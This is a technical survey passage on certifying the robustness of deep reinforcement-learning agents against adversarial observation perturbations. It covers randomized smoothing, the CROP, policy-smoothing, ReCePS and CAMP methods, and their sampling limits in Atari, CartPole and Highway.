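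Sun and colleagues avoid using the range by counting votes. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and an action's share of the votes replaces its rescaled average in the formula. If all 100 copies in their example favoured the same action, the radius would be about 0.12 whatever the range. A slight preference on every copy therefore gives as large a radius as a strong one. The drawback is that votes don't reflect how much better or worse an action is. An action that is slightly better on 60% of the copies and disastrous on the other 40% wins the vote, but it would lose if the Q-values were averaged.

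### How much noise to add

The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise would increase it if q₁ and q₂ stayed the same. But noise also hides the details that make one action better than another, which brings the averages closer together. Suppose q₂ stays at 0.5 while q₁ falls from 0.6 at σ = 0.1 to 0.57 at σ = 0.2 and 0.52 at σ = 0.4. Without the margin, the radius rises from 0.013 to 0.018, then falls to 0.010. At σ = 0.4, the lead is also too small to certify from 10,000 copies.

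The best σ varied widely between games and agents. Wu and colleagues scaled pixels from 0 to 1 and found that σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all agents in Pong. In Freeway, both SA-DQN agents kept their unattacked return at σ = 4, where the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel is four times the difference between black and white, and their certified radii rose to more than 2.0. The radius for RADIAL peaked at 1.6 with σ = 1 and shrank at higher σ. The ordinary DQN and the agent trained with Gaussian noise had small radii at every σ, and their returns fell quickly once σ passed about 0.1.

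A radius of 1.6 is large for an image. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over one 84 × 84 frame, would shift every pixel by almost five grey levels. By the formula, a radius of 1.6 also requires a lead of more than four fifths of the recorded Q-value range when σ is 1. The game itself may explain such a strong preference. The player in Freeway guides a chicken across a busy road, so "up" is usually a good choice, and an agent can score well without reading much detail from the frame.

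In Pong, σ must be small enough for the agent to locate the ball, which limits the radius. With 10,000 copies, the margin alone caps the radius at about 2.25σ, or 0.067 at σ = 0.03. Zhang and colleagues used network bounds to compute certificates that covered a change of one grey level in every pixel, which has an l2 norm of 0.33, five times that cap. Smoothing covers other perturbations, such as a change of 17 grey levels in a single pixel.

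Smoothing can also greatly reduce an agent's return when there is no attack. Sun and colleagues smoothed existing agents without retraining them and averaged their scores over Pong, Freeway and Road Runner, on a scale where an ordinary DQN without smoothing scores 1. Smoothing lowered the ordinary DQN's score to 0.42 and RADIAL's from 0.93 to 0.31. For their own agents they used σ = 0.1 in Pong, more than three times the highest value that Wu and colleagues recommend for most agents. If they used the same σ for the existing agents, that high value would explain part of the loss.

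### Searching for the worst return

One CROP method bounds the return by adding noise to the whole episode, while another, LoRe, uses the radii for single actions. LoRe computes a radius for every alternative action, using that action's average in place of the runner-up's. With a budget of ε per step, an adversary may be able to cause any action whose radius is at most ε. Like the Absolute Worst-Case Reward, LoRe follows every resulting branch of the game and records the lowest return.

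The search starts with ε = 0, where the only possible episode is the unattacked one. LoRe then raises ε to the next value at which some action could change, explores the new branches and updates the lowest return. For example, if the unattacked episode earns 5 points and the smallest radius along it is 0.02, the certified return is 5 for every ε below 0.02. At 0.02, the adversary can change an action and produce an episode worth 3 points. If that new branch contains a step with a radius of 0.01, the adversary can change the action there too and perhaps bring the return down to 1, in which case the certified return drops straight from 5 to 1.

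LoRe bounds the return of every attacked episode from a given start, rather than the average or median return. The bound applies only to that start and to a deterministic game, in which the same actions always produce the same result. The search also needs a simulator that can go back to an earlier state and try another action.

LoRe's certificate is still subject to sampling error, which accumulates over the tree. Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as 0.95 to the power of N, where N is the number of explored states that an adversary could attack. That confidence is 60% for ten states and less than 1% for a hundred. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their own step budget allows a perturbation at every step. A stricter error rate would solve most of this problem. By their calculation, a rate of 0.05/1,000 per state would restore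 95% confidence over 1,000 states and increase the margin only from 1.2% to 2.2% of the range.

Computing time is harder to reduce. Because the number of branches can grow exponentially, some searches took four or five days. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped the Atari episodes after 200 steps. For Highway, their paper's appendix gives a limit of 10 steps, but their results website lists 30. Their version of Highway has five actions, which allows about 10 million action sequences over 10 steps and about 10²¹ over 30.

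The limit was also 10 steps in CartPole, even though it has only two actions, because the agent gets a point at each step and almost every branch has to run to the end. LoRe abandons a branch only once its total reward reaches the lowest return found so far, since later rewards cannot reduce that total. In Atari, rewards are rare, and a single episode with a return of zero ends the search. Wu and colleagues made this shortcut possible by removing the penalty for losing a ball.

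Ten steps are too few to test whether an agent can balance a pole. From an upright start, pushing the cart in the same direction at every step takes about nine steps to tip the pole past its limit. Even an adversary with complete control of the agent could therefore lower the return by only a point or two from the maximum of 10. A high certified return over 10 steps is little evidence that the agent would survive for 200.

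### Nine training algorithms compared

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine agents. They report CartPole and Highway results for all nine, and Atari results for the first six in the table.

| Agent | How it differs from an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | No defence |
| Gaussian-trained | Gaussian noise of σ = 0.005 on every training frame |
| Adversarially trained | A five-step PGD attack on half of the training frames |
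| SA-DQN with PGD | A penalty for changes of action that an attack can find |
| SA-DQN with bounds | The same penalty, computed from bounds on the network |
| RADIAL | A penalty for overlapping bounds, weighted by the lead |
| CARRL | Takes the action with the best worst-case Q-value |
| NoisyNet | Random noise on the network's weights instead of the observation |
| GradDQN | Trains on attacked observations and aims to raise the worst returns |

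The Gaussian-trained agent was trained with noise of only 0.005, which is about 1.3 grey levels and one tenth of what Wang and colleagues used in Atari. Wu and colleagues chose this level because it gave the best results under attack, but they then smoothed the agent with far more noise in Freeway. Its small radii there do not show how an agent would perform if it were trained with as much noise as the smoothing adds.

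No algorithm led in every environment.

| Environment | Most robust actions (LoAct) | Highest certified returns (LoRe) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RADIAL up to σ = 1, both SA-DQN agents at σ = 4 | RADIAL, then SA-DQN with bounds |
| Pong | SA-DQN with bounds | SA-DQN with bounds |
| CartPole | Little difference at small σ, CARRL at larger σ | CARRL or RADIAL at larger σ |
| Highway | CARRL at small σ, SA-DQN with PGD over a wide range of σ | CARRL at small σ, RADIAL at large σ |

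CARRL did well where observations are short. An observation has 4 numbers in CartPole and 25 in this version of Highway, five each for the agent's car and the four nearest vehicles. Wu and colleagues did not run CARRL in Atari because its bounds are practical only for small inputs. The ordinary DQN also performed well under noise in CartPole, where they tested σ up to 0.1. A σ of 0.1 in the pole's angle is almost 6 degrees, about half the tilt that ends an episode.

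In Freeway, RADIAL still had a certified return of 2 points over 200 steps at a step budget of ε = 1.2 with σ = 0.75. With σ = 1, this fell to 1 point. At smaller budgets, less noise gave better guarantees. At ε = 0.001, SA-DQN with bounds had a certified return of 3 with σ = 0.005 but only 1 with large σ. Results in Pong were much weaker, and LoRe certified a return above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small budgets.

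Wu and colleagues also ran a PGD attack from the same starting state to see how tight the certificates were. For many budgets, the attacked return equaled LoRe's lower bound, so the bound was the exact worst case. In Highway, a clear gap remained for RADIAL and CARRL at large σ. Either a stronger attack could have lowered the return further, or the search included actions that no real perturbation could cause.

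Wu and colleagues evaluated the ordinary DQN, both SA-DQN agents and RADIAL using trained networks that other researchers had released. Training the same algorithms again could produce different radii, so a narrow lead in one game may not reflect a better algorithm.

### How the radius rises and falls in Pong

Certified radii in Pong rose and fell in a cycle for all agents. In the two rallies that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the cycle took about 80 frames and ended with a point for the agent. The radius was small while the ball flew towards the opponent. It grew slowly after the opponent returned the ball, and quickly as the ball approached the agent's paddle. When the opponent missed and the ball left the screen, the radius dropped sharply.

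This follows from the formula, because all moves have nearly the same Q-value while the ball is far away, but the best move's Q-value is much higher than the others once a single move decides the point. The share of certified steps in an episode can therefore make the agent look more fragile than it is, since harmless steps count as much as decisive ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest using this pattern to design better training, and Wang and colleagues later included the radii of individual steps in CAMP's training objective. But a small radius can still be harmful. While the ball is still approaching, an adversary could make the agent move the paddle to the wrong end of the screen through a series of small changes to its observations. By the time the radius is large, the paddle may be too far away to reach the ball, even if the agent makes the right move at every remaining step.

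## Certifying the return of a whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly, because a radius for a single action does not show how many points the agent would lose if that action changed. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation, and the agent acts on the noisy version. The agent plays thousands of episodes this way without an adversary. A formula then converts the recorded returns into a lower bound on the return under any attack within an episode budget τ.

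A policy-smoothed agent acts as fast as an ordinary DQN because it uses one noisy copy of the observation at each step, whereas LoAct averages over 10,000. However, the policy-smoothed agent's choices are partly random, and the guarantee concerns its returns over many episodes, so any single episode can still go badly.

The game may also be random, which LoRe's search does not allow. In the Atari games that Kumar and colleagues used, the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, so altered observations would not affect it.

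### Why the proof for images is not enough

One could try to treat the whole episode as a single long input. A 200-step CartPole episode contains 800 observed numbers, and the noise added to them is spread equally in all directions in 800 dimensions. If an adversary had to choose every perturbation in advance, it would shift this noise distribution by a distance of at most τ. The formula of Cohen and colleagues would then apply, with "the return is at least 150" in place of a class label such as "cat".

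A real adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing how the agent has acted so far. Suppose it has a budget of 0.2 and leaves the first observation alone. It then uses the whole 0.2 on the second observation to hide the resulting lean, but only if noise made the agent push the wrong way. Whether the second observation shifts therefore depends on the noise at the first step. This distorts the distribution of noisy observations instead of shifting it as a whole, and the proof for images compares only isotropic Gaussians with equal variance.

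The adversary can do this without seeing the noise, because the agent's actions reveal some of it. The proof by Kumar and colleagues covers a stronger adversary that knows all the earlier noise exactly but must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. The guarantee therefore does not cover an adversary that can predict the agent's random numbers.

### Reducing any attack to a single shift

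The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the worst case when one probability distribution replaces another. Among all events that have a given probability under the first distribution, it finds the one that has the lowest probability under the second. Kumar and colleagues proved a version for adaptive adversaries. Let P be the probability that the smoothed agent's return reaches some threshold without an attack, and P′ the same probability under attack. The proof simplifies the adversary in four steps:

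1. An adversary who makes random choices is no more dangerous than one who follows a fixed rule, because some outcome of its coin flips must do at least as much harm as the average.
2. In the worst case, the adversary loses nothing by using its whole budget.
3. Take the last two perturbations, and suppose their sizes are 0.3 and 0.4. Together they move the noise for those two steps by √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The cloud is round, so the worst-case probability depends on the distance and not on the direction. A single shift of 0.5 at the earlier of the two steps is therefore just as harmful.
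4. Repeating this merges the perturbations from the end of the episode backwards, until only one shift of size τ remains, in a single number of the first observation.

The third step works because the adversary always spends whatever budget is left. The direction of its last perturbation may depend on the noise just before it, but the size may not. The adversary at the end of the argument is no longer adaptive, since it acts before the agent has drawn any noise. The usual formula for a shifted cloud then gives

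P′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ)

This is the same expression as for images. It does not include the number of steps or the size of an observation, so the loss depends only on P and the ratio of the budget to the noise.

A single shift at the first step is rarely the best attack on a real game. In CartPole, the agent could usually recover from it. But Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The agent wins if one noisy number stays below a limit, so a shift of τ towards that limit lowers the chance of winning to the value in the formula. As with images, no better bound is therefore possible from P alone, even though this one is pessimistic for many games.

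### One round of Pong

In one-round Pong, the expected return is the probability of winning. Suppose the smoothed agent wins with probability at least 0.9 without an attack. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attack with τ = σ lowers this to 0.28, which corresponds to a guaranteed win probability of 0.61. An attack with τ = 2.5σ lowers it to −1.22, which corresponds to a guaranteed win probability of 0.11.

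These budgets allow only small changes to the screen image. If σ is 12.75 grey levels, as in the Atari experiments by Wang and colleagues, a budget of τ = σ lets the adversary change one pixel by 12.75 levels once in the whole round. Spread evenly over all the pixels of one frame, the same budget changes each by 0.15 of a level.

Increasing σ makes a given attack smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the agent play worse in every episode, attacked or not. Suppose doubling σ lowers the unattacked win probability from 0.9 to 0.8. For an attack equal to the original σ, the guaranteed win probability barely changes, from 0.61 to 0.63. For an attack 2.5 times the original σ, it rises from 0.11 to 0.34. Extra noise therefore helps mainly against large attacks.

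### From probabilities to an average return

Most games have more than two outcomes. If returns are non-negative whole numbers, the average return equals the probability of scoring at least 1, plus the probability of scoring at least 2, and so on. The formula gives a lower bound for each of these probabilities, and the sum of these bounds is a lower bound on the average return. For returns that are not whole numbers, an integral replaces the sum.

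The table shows the calculation for an invented game with returns from 0 to 4.

| Threshold | No attack | τ = 0.5σ | τ = σ | τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| At least 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| At least 3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| At least 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Average return | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.15 | 1.12 |

Points that the agent almost always scores remain certified under larger attacks than points it scores only in its better episodes. At τ = σ, the certified probability of scoring the first point is more than nine tenths of its value without an attack, while for the fourth point it is about a fifth. An agent that reliably scores 3 can therefore have a better certificate than one that averages slightly more but varies widely.

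In CartPole, scoring at least t points means surviving until step t. The certified return is the sum of 200 survival probabilities, each lowered by the formula.

### How many episodes a certificate needs

The certifier has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of episodes. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once. For m episodes and an accepted error rate α, the correction is

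√(ln(2/α) / 2m)

With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin for sampling error is 0.0136. To certify a win probability of 0.9 in Pong, an agent must therefore win about 91.4% of its test rounds. Even an agent that wins all 10,000 can be certified only at 0.9864. Because Φ⁻¹(0.9864) is about 2.2, its guaranteed win probability falls to 50% at τ = 2.2σ.

The Clopper-Pearson method suits a single probability better. It calculates the limit from the exact probability of observing a given number of successes. If an agent's true win probability were below 0.9997, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 10,000 rounds in a row, so a perfect record supports a claim of at least 0.9997. Using this limit extends the 50% point from 2.2σ to about 3.4σ.

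| Attack budget | Win probability of at least 0.9 | 10,000 wins, DKW | 10,000 wins, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| τ = σ | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| τ = 2σ | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| τ = 2.5σ | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| τ = 3σ | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson method to each of the 200 survival probabilities. They required 99.975% confidence for each one, so that the chance of an error in any of them was at most 5%. For an agent that never drops the pole in 10,000 episodes, the certified return at τ = 2σ would be about 175 with this method, compared with 117 under the DKW inequality.

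In the experiments, the Clopper-Pearson certificates were only slightly better than the DKW certificates. The Clopper-Pearson method helps most when a probability is close to 0 or 1. For a survival probability of 0.5, its stricter confidence level makes the correction about 0.017, which is larger than the DKW correction of 0.0136.

Playing more episodes raises the ceiling on the guarantee slowly. To reach a 50% guarantee at 4σ, an agent would need about 95,000 consecutive wins, and at 5σ more than 10 million. At 0.4 seconds per round, roughly the speed that Kumar and colleagues measured in Pong, the first would take about 10 hours and the second about seven weeks. The largest Atari attack that Wang and colleagues ran had a budget of 7σ. A 50% guarantee against it would take more than two trillion consecutive wins, so no practical amount of testing could provide one at that noise level.

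### Certified results in four environments

Kumar and colleagues trained and tested their agents with noise, and played 10,000 episodes for each certificate. They certified agents for CartPole, one-round Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

| Environment | What counts as the return | Time to play 10,000 episodes | Certified return compared with an undefended agent under attack |
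|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one or five frames | Steps survived, up to 200 | 20 to 33 minutes | Higher at large budgets |
| Pong, one round | 1 for a win | A little over an hour | Higher |
| Freeway, hard mode, 250 steps | Game score | Almost 4 hours | No clear advantage claimed |
| Mountain Car | 1 for reaching the top within 999 steps | About 2 to 2.5 hours | No clear advantage claimed |

The undefended agent faced only one actual attack, so a certified return higher than its return under that attack is strong evidence that smoothing helped. Smoothing may also have helped where the certified return is no higher.

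Certifying returns has an advantage in Mountain Car, where the agent picks its acceleration from a continuous range. Almost any change to an observation alters the action slightly, so a certificate that requires the action to stay exactly the same is useless, but a guarantee on the probability of reaching the top is still meaningful.

Training was unstable in Freeway, so Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at each noise level and kept the one that scored best in validation games. The certificate for that agent is still valid, but a new agent trained the same way could easily have a worse one.

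The sampling limit is severe for images. With σ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (12.75 grey levels), even the Clopper-Pearson ceiling of 3.4σ gives a total l2 budget of 0.17 for the whole episode, enough to change every pixel in a single frame by half a grey level. The certificates that Zhang and colleagues computed from network bounds cover a change of one full grey level in every pixel of every frame. Over 250 frames, that change has an l2 norm of 5.2, about thirty times the sampling budget, though their certificates do not cover larger changes to single pixels.

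### Why a full game of Pong has no useful certificate

The method failed for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals, because the certified return was lower than the return the undefended agent kept under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which is based on a worst case where one perturbation can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, a lost round has little effect on the next one because only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over.

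Suppose a match has 20 independent rounds, and the agent wins each with a probability of 0.9. An adversary with a total budget of √20 × σ ≈ 4.5σ can use σ on each round. Applying the formula to each round separately guarantees a win probability of 0.61 per round, or about 12 wins in the match. No other division of the budget would reduce that total further.

The formula can also be applied to the whole match, using 10,000 sampled matches and the DKW inequality. Even for the easiest threshold, at least one win, the sample supports a probability of no more than 0.9864. A budget of 4.5σ reduces this to about 0.012, and the values for the other 19 thresholds are no higher. The certified total is therefore at most a quarter of a win.

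Both calculations use the same agent and attack, but the first also uses the fact that rounds do not affect each other, which a method that looks only at total returns cannot use. A round-by-round certificate for the real game would have to account for what carries over between rounds, but even a rough limit on that effect could help far more than additional test games.

### Converting a budget per step

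In CROP, Wu and colleagues also certify the return of whole episodes, using a method called GRe. Their agent likewise adds one draw of noise to each observation, but their adversary has a budget of ε per step. Over H steps, this gives a total budget of ε√H, which GRe uses in two bounds.

The first concerns the average return. It starts from the average without an attack and subtracts

(Jmax − Jmin) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

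where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest returns the game allows. A Hoeffding margin for sampling error comes off as well. In CartPole, the range is 200 points. With ε = 0.15σ and H = 200, the formula subtracts about 339 points from a return that cannot exceed 200. The result is a true statement but an empty one, and Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose for practical use.

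The bound is loose because it uses only the range of possible returns and ignores how the agent's actual returns are distributed. Its constant, √(2/π) or about 0.80, is also twice as large as necessary. The steepest slope of Φ is 0.40, so the policy smoothing formula implies that no probability can fall by more than 0.40 for each σ of budget.

The second bound concerns a percentile, such as the median. To certify the p-th percentile under attack, GRe looks up a lower percentile p′ of the returns without an attack:

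p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0. The table shows how episode length affects the result.

| Environment | Steps (H) | Total for ε = 0.05σ | Percentile that bounds the median | Largest ε that 10,000 episodes can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30 | 0.27σ | 39th | 0.63σ |
| CartPole | 200 | 0.71σ | 24th | 0.24σ |
| Pong and Freeway | 500 | 1.12σ | 13th | 0.15σ |

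In CartPole, for example, an adversary with ε = 0.05σ cannot push the median return below the return that the agent exceeds in 76% of unattacked episodes. The same budget per step lowers the certified percentile p′ further in Atari only because the episodes are longer. The last column reflects the sampling limit, since once p′ falls to about the 0.03rd percentile, even the lowest return in 10,000 episodes is not a reliable lower bound.

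The bounds can differ widely for the same agent. For example, suppose again that a CartPole agent scores 200 in nine out of ten episodes and 20 in the rest, this time with noise but no attack. Ignoring sampling error, its certified median is still 200 against an attack with a total budget just under 1.28σ. At that budget, policy smoothing certifies an average of about 110, while GRe's formula for the average gives −22. With a budget slightly above 1.28σ, the certified median drops to 20. A slightly larger budget can therefore sharply lower a high certified median, so one should check several percentiles or the average before trusting it.

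Wu and colleagues note that GRe cannot be applied against an adaptive attacker, because their proof requires a noise sequence that is known in advance. Kumar and colleagues' proof covers adaptive attackers for the percentile bound, and inserting τ = ε√H into its formula gives the same p′.

A per-step budget also converts to a large budget over a whole episode. In Everett and colleagues' CartPole test, the adversary could shift each of the four numbers in the observation by 0.075 at every step, which has an l2 norm of 0.15 per step and 2.12 over 200 steps. To certify even a 50% chance of surviving the full episode from 10,000 flawless runs, policy smoothing would need a σ of almost 0.7. For the pole's angle, that is noise with a standard deviation of almost 40 degrees, while a tilt of 12 degrees ends the episode.

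### GRe results for existing agents

Wu and colleagues used GRe to compare the same agents they had tested on single actions, and most experiments took less than three hours. RADIAL had the best certified medians in Freeway. In Pong, the two SA-DQN agents did best, each at different noise levels. CARRL led in Highway at small σ and RADIAL at large σ. In CartPole, the agents had similar results at small σ. CARRL and RADIAL stood out as σ grew, and the adversarially trained agent and GradDQN also did well at large σ.

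In Freeway, more noise again helped only the SA-DQN agents and RADIAL, whose certified medians hardly fell when σ and ε increased together. The ranking does not show which agent would perform best if all of them trained with the noise they later faced, as Kumar and colleagues' agents did.

GRe's guarantees cover much smaller perturbations per step than LoRe's. With σ = 0.75 in Freeway, the sampling limit restricts GRe to about ε = 0.115, while LoRe still gave RADIAL a useful guarantee at ε = 1.2. LoRe treats the perturbation at each step separately, while GRe counts all perturbations toward one total. But GRe's guarantees cover 500 steps and the full range of starting positions.

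### Bounds from convex optimization

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) replaces the threshold-by-threshold calculation with an optimization problem. An attack of limited size can change the probabilities of different episodes only by a limited amount. The paper's method, ReCePS, measures that change with an f-divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. It then looks for the lowest average return among all distributions within the allowed divergence. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the true optimum without getting stuck at a local one.

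The procedure uses 1,000 episodes to tune the problem's two parameters and 10,000 more to compute the bound with 99% confidence. Mu and colleagues compared the results with policy smoothing in CartPole, at σ = 0.2 and 0.4, and in Freeway, at σ = 0.03 and 0.05. Their certified returns were higher than policy smoothing's as the attack budget grew, most clearly in Freeway, but the advantage shrank with more noise. They suggest this is because returns vary more at high noise, which makes the averages in the optimization less accurate. For each budget, the calculation took 0.016 seconds in CartPole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing, and 0.03 seconds for both methods in Freeway. These times are negligible compared with the time needed to play the episodes.

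The improvement is hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' claim that their certificates are the best possible without further assumptions about the game. That claim extends from one threshold to the average return. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as a single noisy number rises, one shift of size τ produces the worst case for every threshold at once. Therefore, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns under noise can give a higher bound on the average.

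Mu and colleagues argue that splitting returns into thresholds loses information. This is true if the thresholds are far apart, but returns in CartPole and Freeway are whole numbers, so a threshold at each one loses nothing. The two methods correct for sampling error differently, which could explain some of the new method's gain. If it doesn't explain all of the gain, either the older method was looser in this comparison than it had to be, or the new bound is stronger than the episodes justify. Until someone settles this, the older bound is safer to rely on.

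ReCePS also certifies returns against attacks measured in the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Policy smoothing with Gaussian noise already provides such a guarantee, because the l2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its l1 norm. A certificate for an l2 budget of τ therefore covers every attack with an l1 budget of τ.

In one extension, an adversary replaces some of the agent's actions instead of altering its observations. The budget is the number of actions replaced. As a defence, the agent deliberately takes the worst action with a fixed probability (0.16 or 0.3 in CartPole) during both training and testing. Mu and colleagues report that the higher probability made the agent more robust in tests with budgets of up to 10 actions.

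### Certificates for cautious users

Later work has kept the smoothed agent but changed either its training or the quantity certified. Wang and colleagues contribute a training method, CAMP, and evaluate the resulting agents with the existing policy-smoothing certificate. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies an exponential utility instead of the average return. This utility gives bad episodes much more weight than good ones.

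In one common form, this utility is

−(1/β) · ln(average of e^(−β × return))

where a larger β means more caution. For the CartPole agent that fails in one episode out of ten, the utility with β = 0.05 is only 66, because the rare failures dominate it.

The policy smoothing formula limits the whole distribution of returns, so it can also bound the utility. At τ = 1.28σ, the worst distribution it allows for this agent is a return of 200 in half the episodes and 20 in the other half. This gives a utility of about 34, although the certified median is still 200 just below that budget.

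## Training agents to obtain better certificates

More smoothing noise extends the attack budget that a certificate can cover, but it also lowers the returns being certified. Training the agent to play better under noise can ease this trade-off, and even a small improvement can raise the guarantee considerably. For example, if training raises a Pong agent's chance of winning a noisy round from 0.8 to 0.9, the guaranteed win probability rises from 0.44 to 0.61 for an attack of τ = σ, and from 0.12 to 0.24 for τ = 2σ.

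### Adding noise during training

The usual approach is Gaussian training, which adds noise to the observations while the agent learns. The loss is the ordinary squared error with noisy inputs:

[Q(s + n, a) − (r + γ · max Q(s′ + n′, a′))]²

Here n and n′ are separate draws of Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues note that the training noise should match the smoothing noise, because a mismatch lowers the return in testing.

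Noise narrows the Q-gap even in a well-trained network. Suppose pushing towards the side where the pole leans is worth 50 points and pushing the other way is worth 30. If a noisy reading comes from a right-leaning pole 60% of the time, the network minimizes squared error by outputting the averages, 42 for "right" and 38 for "left". The gap is then 4, compared with 20 without noise.

In the CartPole tests with σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the noise on the pole's angle is almost as large as the tilt that ends an episode. An agent that sees five frames can average out some of this noise. The average of five independent readings with σ = 0.4 has a standard deviation of only 0.18, although the pole also moves a little between frames.

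NoisyNet instead adds random noise to the weights of the network's linear layers, mainly to help the agent explore. It was a poor defence in tests by Wang and colleagues, who trained all methods with noise of the same scale. In CartPole, NoisyNet had lower certified returns than Gaussian training, and with single frames and σ = 0.2 it obtained no useful certificate. They suspect that the random weights kept the network from learning the task when each observation contained so little information.

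### The radius that CAMP tries to enlarge

Wang and colleagues developed CAMP (Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy) because Gaussian training does not directly optimize for a large certified radius. For policy smoothing, the certified radius for a target return ξ is the largest budget τ at which the certified return is at least ξ. The certifier finds this radius by playing thousands of games and then trying different values of τ. This procedure gives no gradient, so training cannot use it to adjust the network's weights.

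The derivation of CAMP therefore replaces the radius with simpler quantities. The certified return is a sum over all the sampled returns, and the first replacement keeps only the term for the lowest one, r₁. This gives the radius

σ · (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁))

where P₁ is a statistical lower limit on the probability of scoring at least r₁.

This formula is valid but discards most of the information from the games. For the CartPole agent that scores 200 in nine out of ten episodes and 20 in the rest, the full calculation with 10,000 episodes certifies an average return of 100 up to about τ = 1.3σ. The simplified formula cannot certify 100 because it cannot handle targets above the lowest return, 20. In one-round Pong, a single loss in 10,000 games makes r₁ zero, which leaves ξ/r₁ undefined.

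The formula also offers little guidance for training, because the radius depends on the agent only through its worst game. Every sampled return is at least r₁ by definition, so the DKW inequality gives a P₁ of about 0.986 for any agent that plays 10,000 games.

Wang and colleagues next derive a "soft" radius from the average return J under noise:

σ · (Φ⁻¹((J − A)/(B − A)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − A)/(B − A)))

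A and B are the lowest and highest possible returns. The same CartPole agent averages 182 on a scale from 0 to 200, so for a target of 100 the soft radius is 1.34σ. Ignoring sampling error, the policy smoothing formula gives 1.42σ. The soft radius is never larger, because that formula lowers small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and replacing a spread of probabilities with their average, as the soft radius does, can only reduce the result.

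The soft radius is a much better basis for training because it grows whenever the average return under noise grows. However, this is a reason to use any method that raises that average, including Gaussian training.

The argument for widening the Q-gap comes from the last step, which divides the problem into single decisions. Each decision has a radius of the same form as the one in LoAct, computed from the average Q-values of the best action and the runner-up. If every perturbation stays within the radius for its decision, the best action always keeps the highest average Q-value, and the optimal return does not fall.

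This result assumes that the Q-values come from an optimal network. A trained network can rank the actions incorrectly, and a wider gap then makes the wrong action harder to change. Wang and colleagues list this among CAMP's limitations. The result also concerns Q-values averaged over noise, whereas a policy-smoothed agent acts on a single noisy observation. Even if pushing right has the higher average Q-value, the noise in one observation can make the agent push left.

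The derivation therefore gives a reason to try widening the Q-gap, but it doesn't prove that this will work. The final certificates are computed from the returns in 10,000 noisy games and don't depend on the derivation. Two agents with the same returns under noise receive the same certificate, even if their Q-gaps differ. CAMP can improve the certificates only if wider gaps make the agent play better or more reliably under noise.

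### Widening the Q-gap

CAMP's robustness loss for a noisy observation is

λ · max(0, η − Q-gap)

This is a hinge loss, weighted by λ, which falls as the gap widens and stays at zero once the gap reaches η. Wang and colleagues set η to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the training batch. If the batch's Q-values run from 0 to 50 and the two actions have Q-values of 48.2 and 47.9, the loss is 49.7λ. Training raises the first value and lowers the second.

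With a fixed η, the network could satisfy the loss by scaling up all its Q-values, which would not enlarge the per-step radius. The adaptive η would grow by the same factor, so scaling would not help satisfy the loss.

The loss applies only if a second network, the reference network, also ranks the preferred action at least as high as the runner-up. (The printed formula uses the trained network itself for this check, which would make it pass every time, but the accompanying explanation assigns the check to the reference network.)

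Adding the hinge loss to the ordinary DQN loss inflates the Q-values. Suppose the hinge loss pushes the top Q-value 1 point too high in every state, and the discount factor is 0.99. The Bellman target for the previous state includes that value, so the target rises by 0.99. The hinge loss adds another 1 point there, which brings the excess to 1.99. Many steps further back, the excess approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, while a perfect CartPole episode of 200 steps is worth only about 87 points after discounting. Wang and colleagues found that this overestimation made training unstable.

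### Imitating a reference network

Policy imitation avoids the problem by training two separate networks. The reference network learns the values of actions with the Gaussian training loss. The primary network, which becomes the finished agent, learns from the hinge loss and an imitation loss. It never uses its own Q-values as targets, so widening the gaps between them in one state does not raise the targets in another.

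The imitation loss uses a softmax function to turn each network's Q-values into shares that add up to 1. For example, reference values of 2 for "right" and 1 for "left" become 0.73 and 0.27. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two networks' shares, which is smallest when they match. Values of 102 and 101 would give the same shares, so the primary network's outputs no longer have to be accurate estimates of the return.

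The two losses conflict when the networks agree on the best action. In the example, the imitation loss is smallest at a gap of 1, while the hinge loss is lower at wider gaps. With two actions and η held fixed during an update, widening the gap by one unit lowers the hinge loss by λ and raises the imitation loss by less than 0.5. If λ is at least 0.5, widening the gap lowers the total loss until the gap reaches η. The imitation loss mainly determines which action the primary network ranks highest, and has little effect on the size of the gap.

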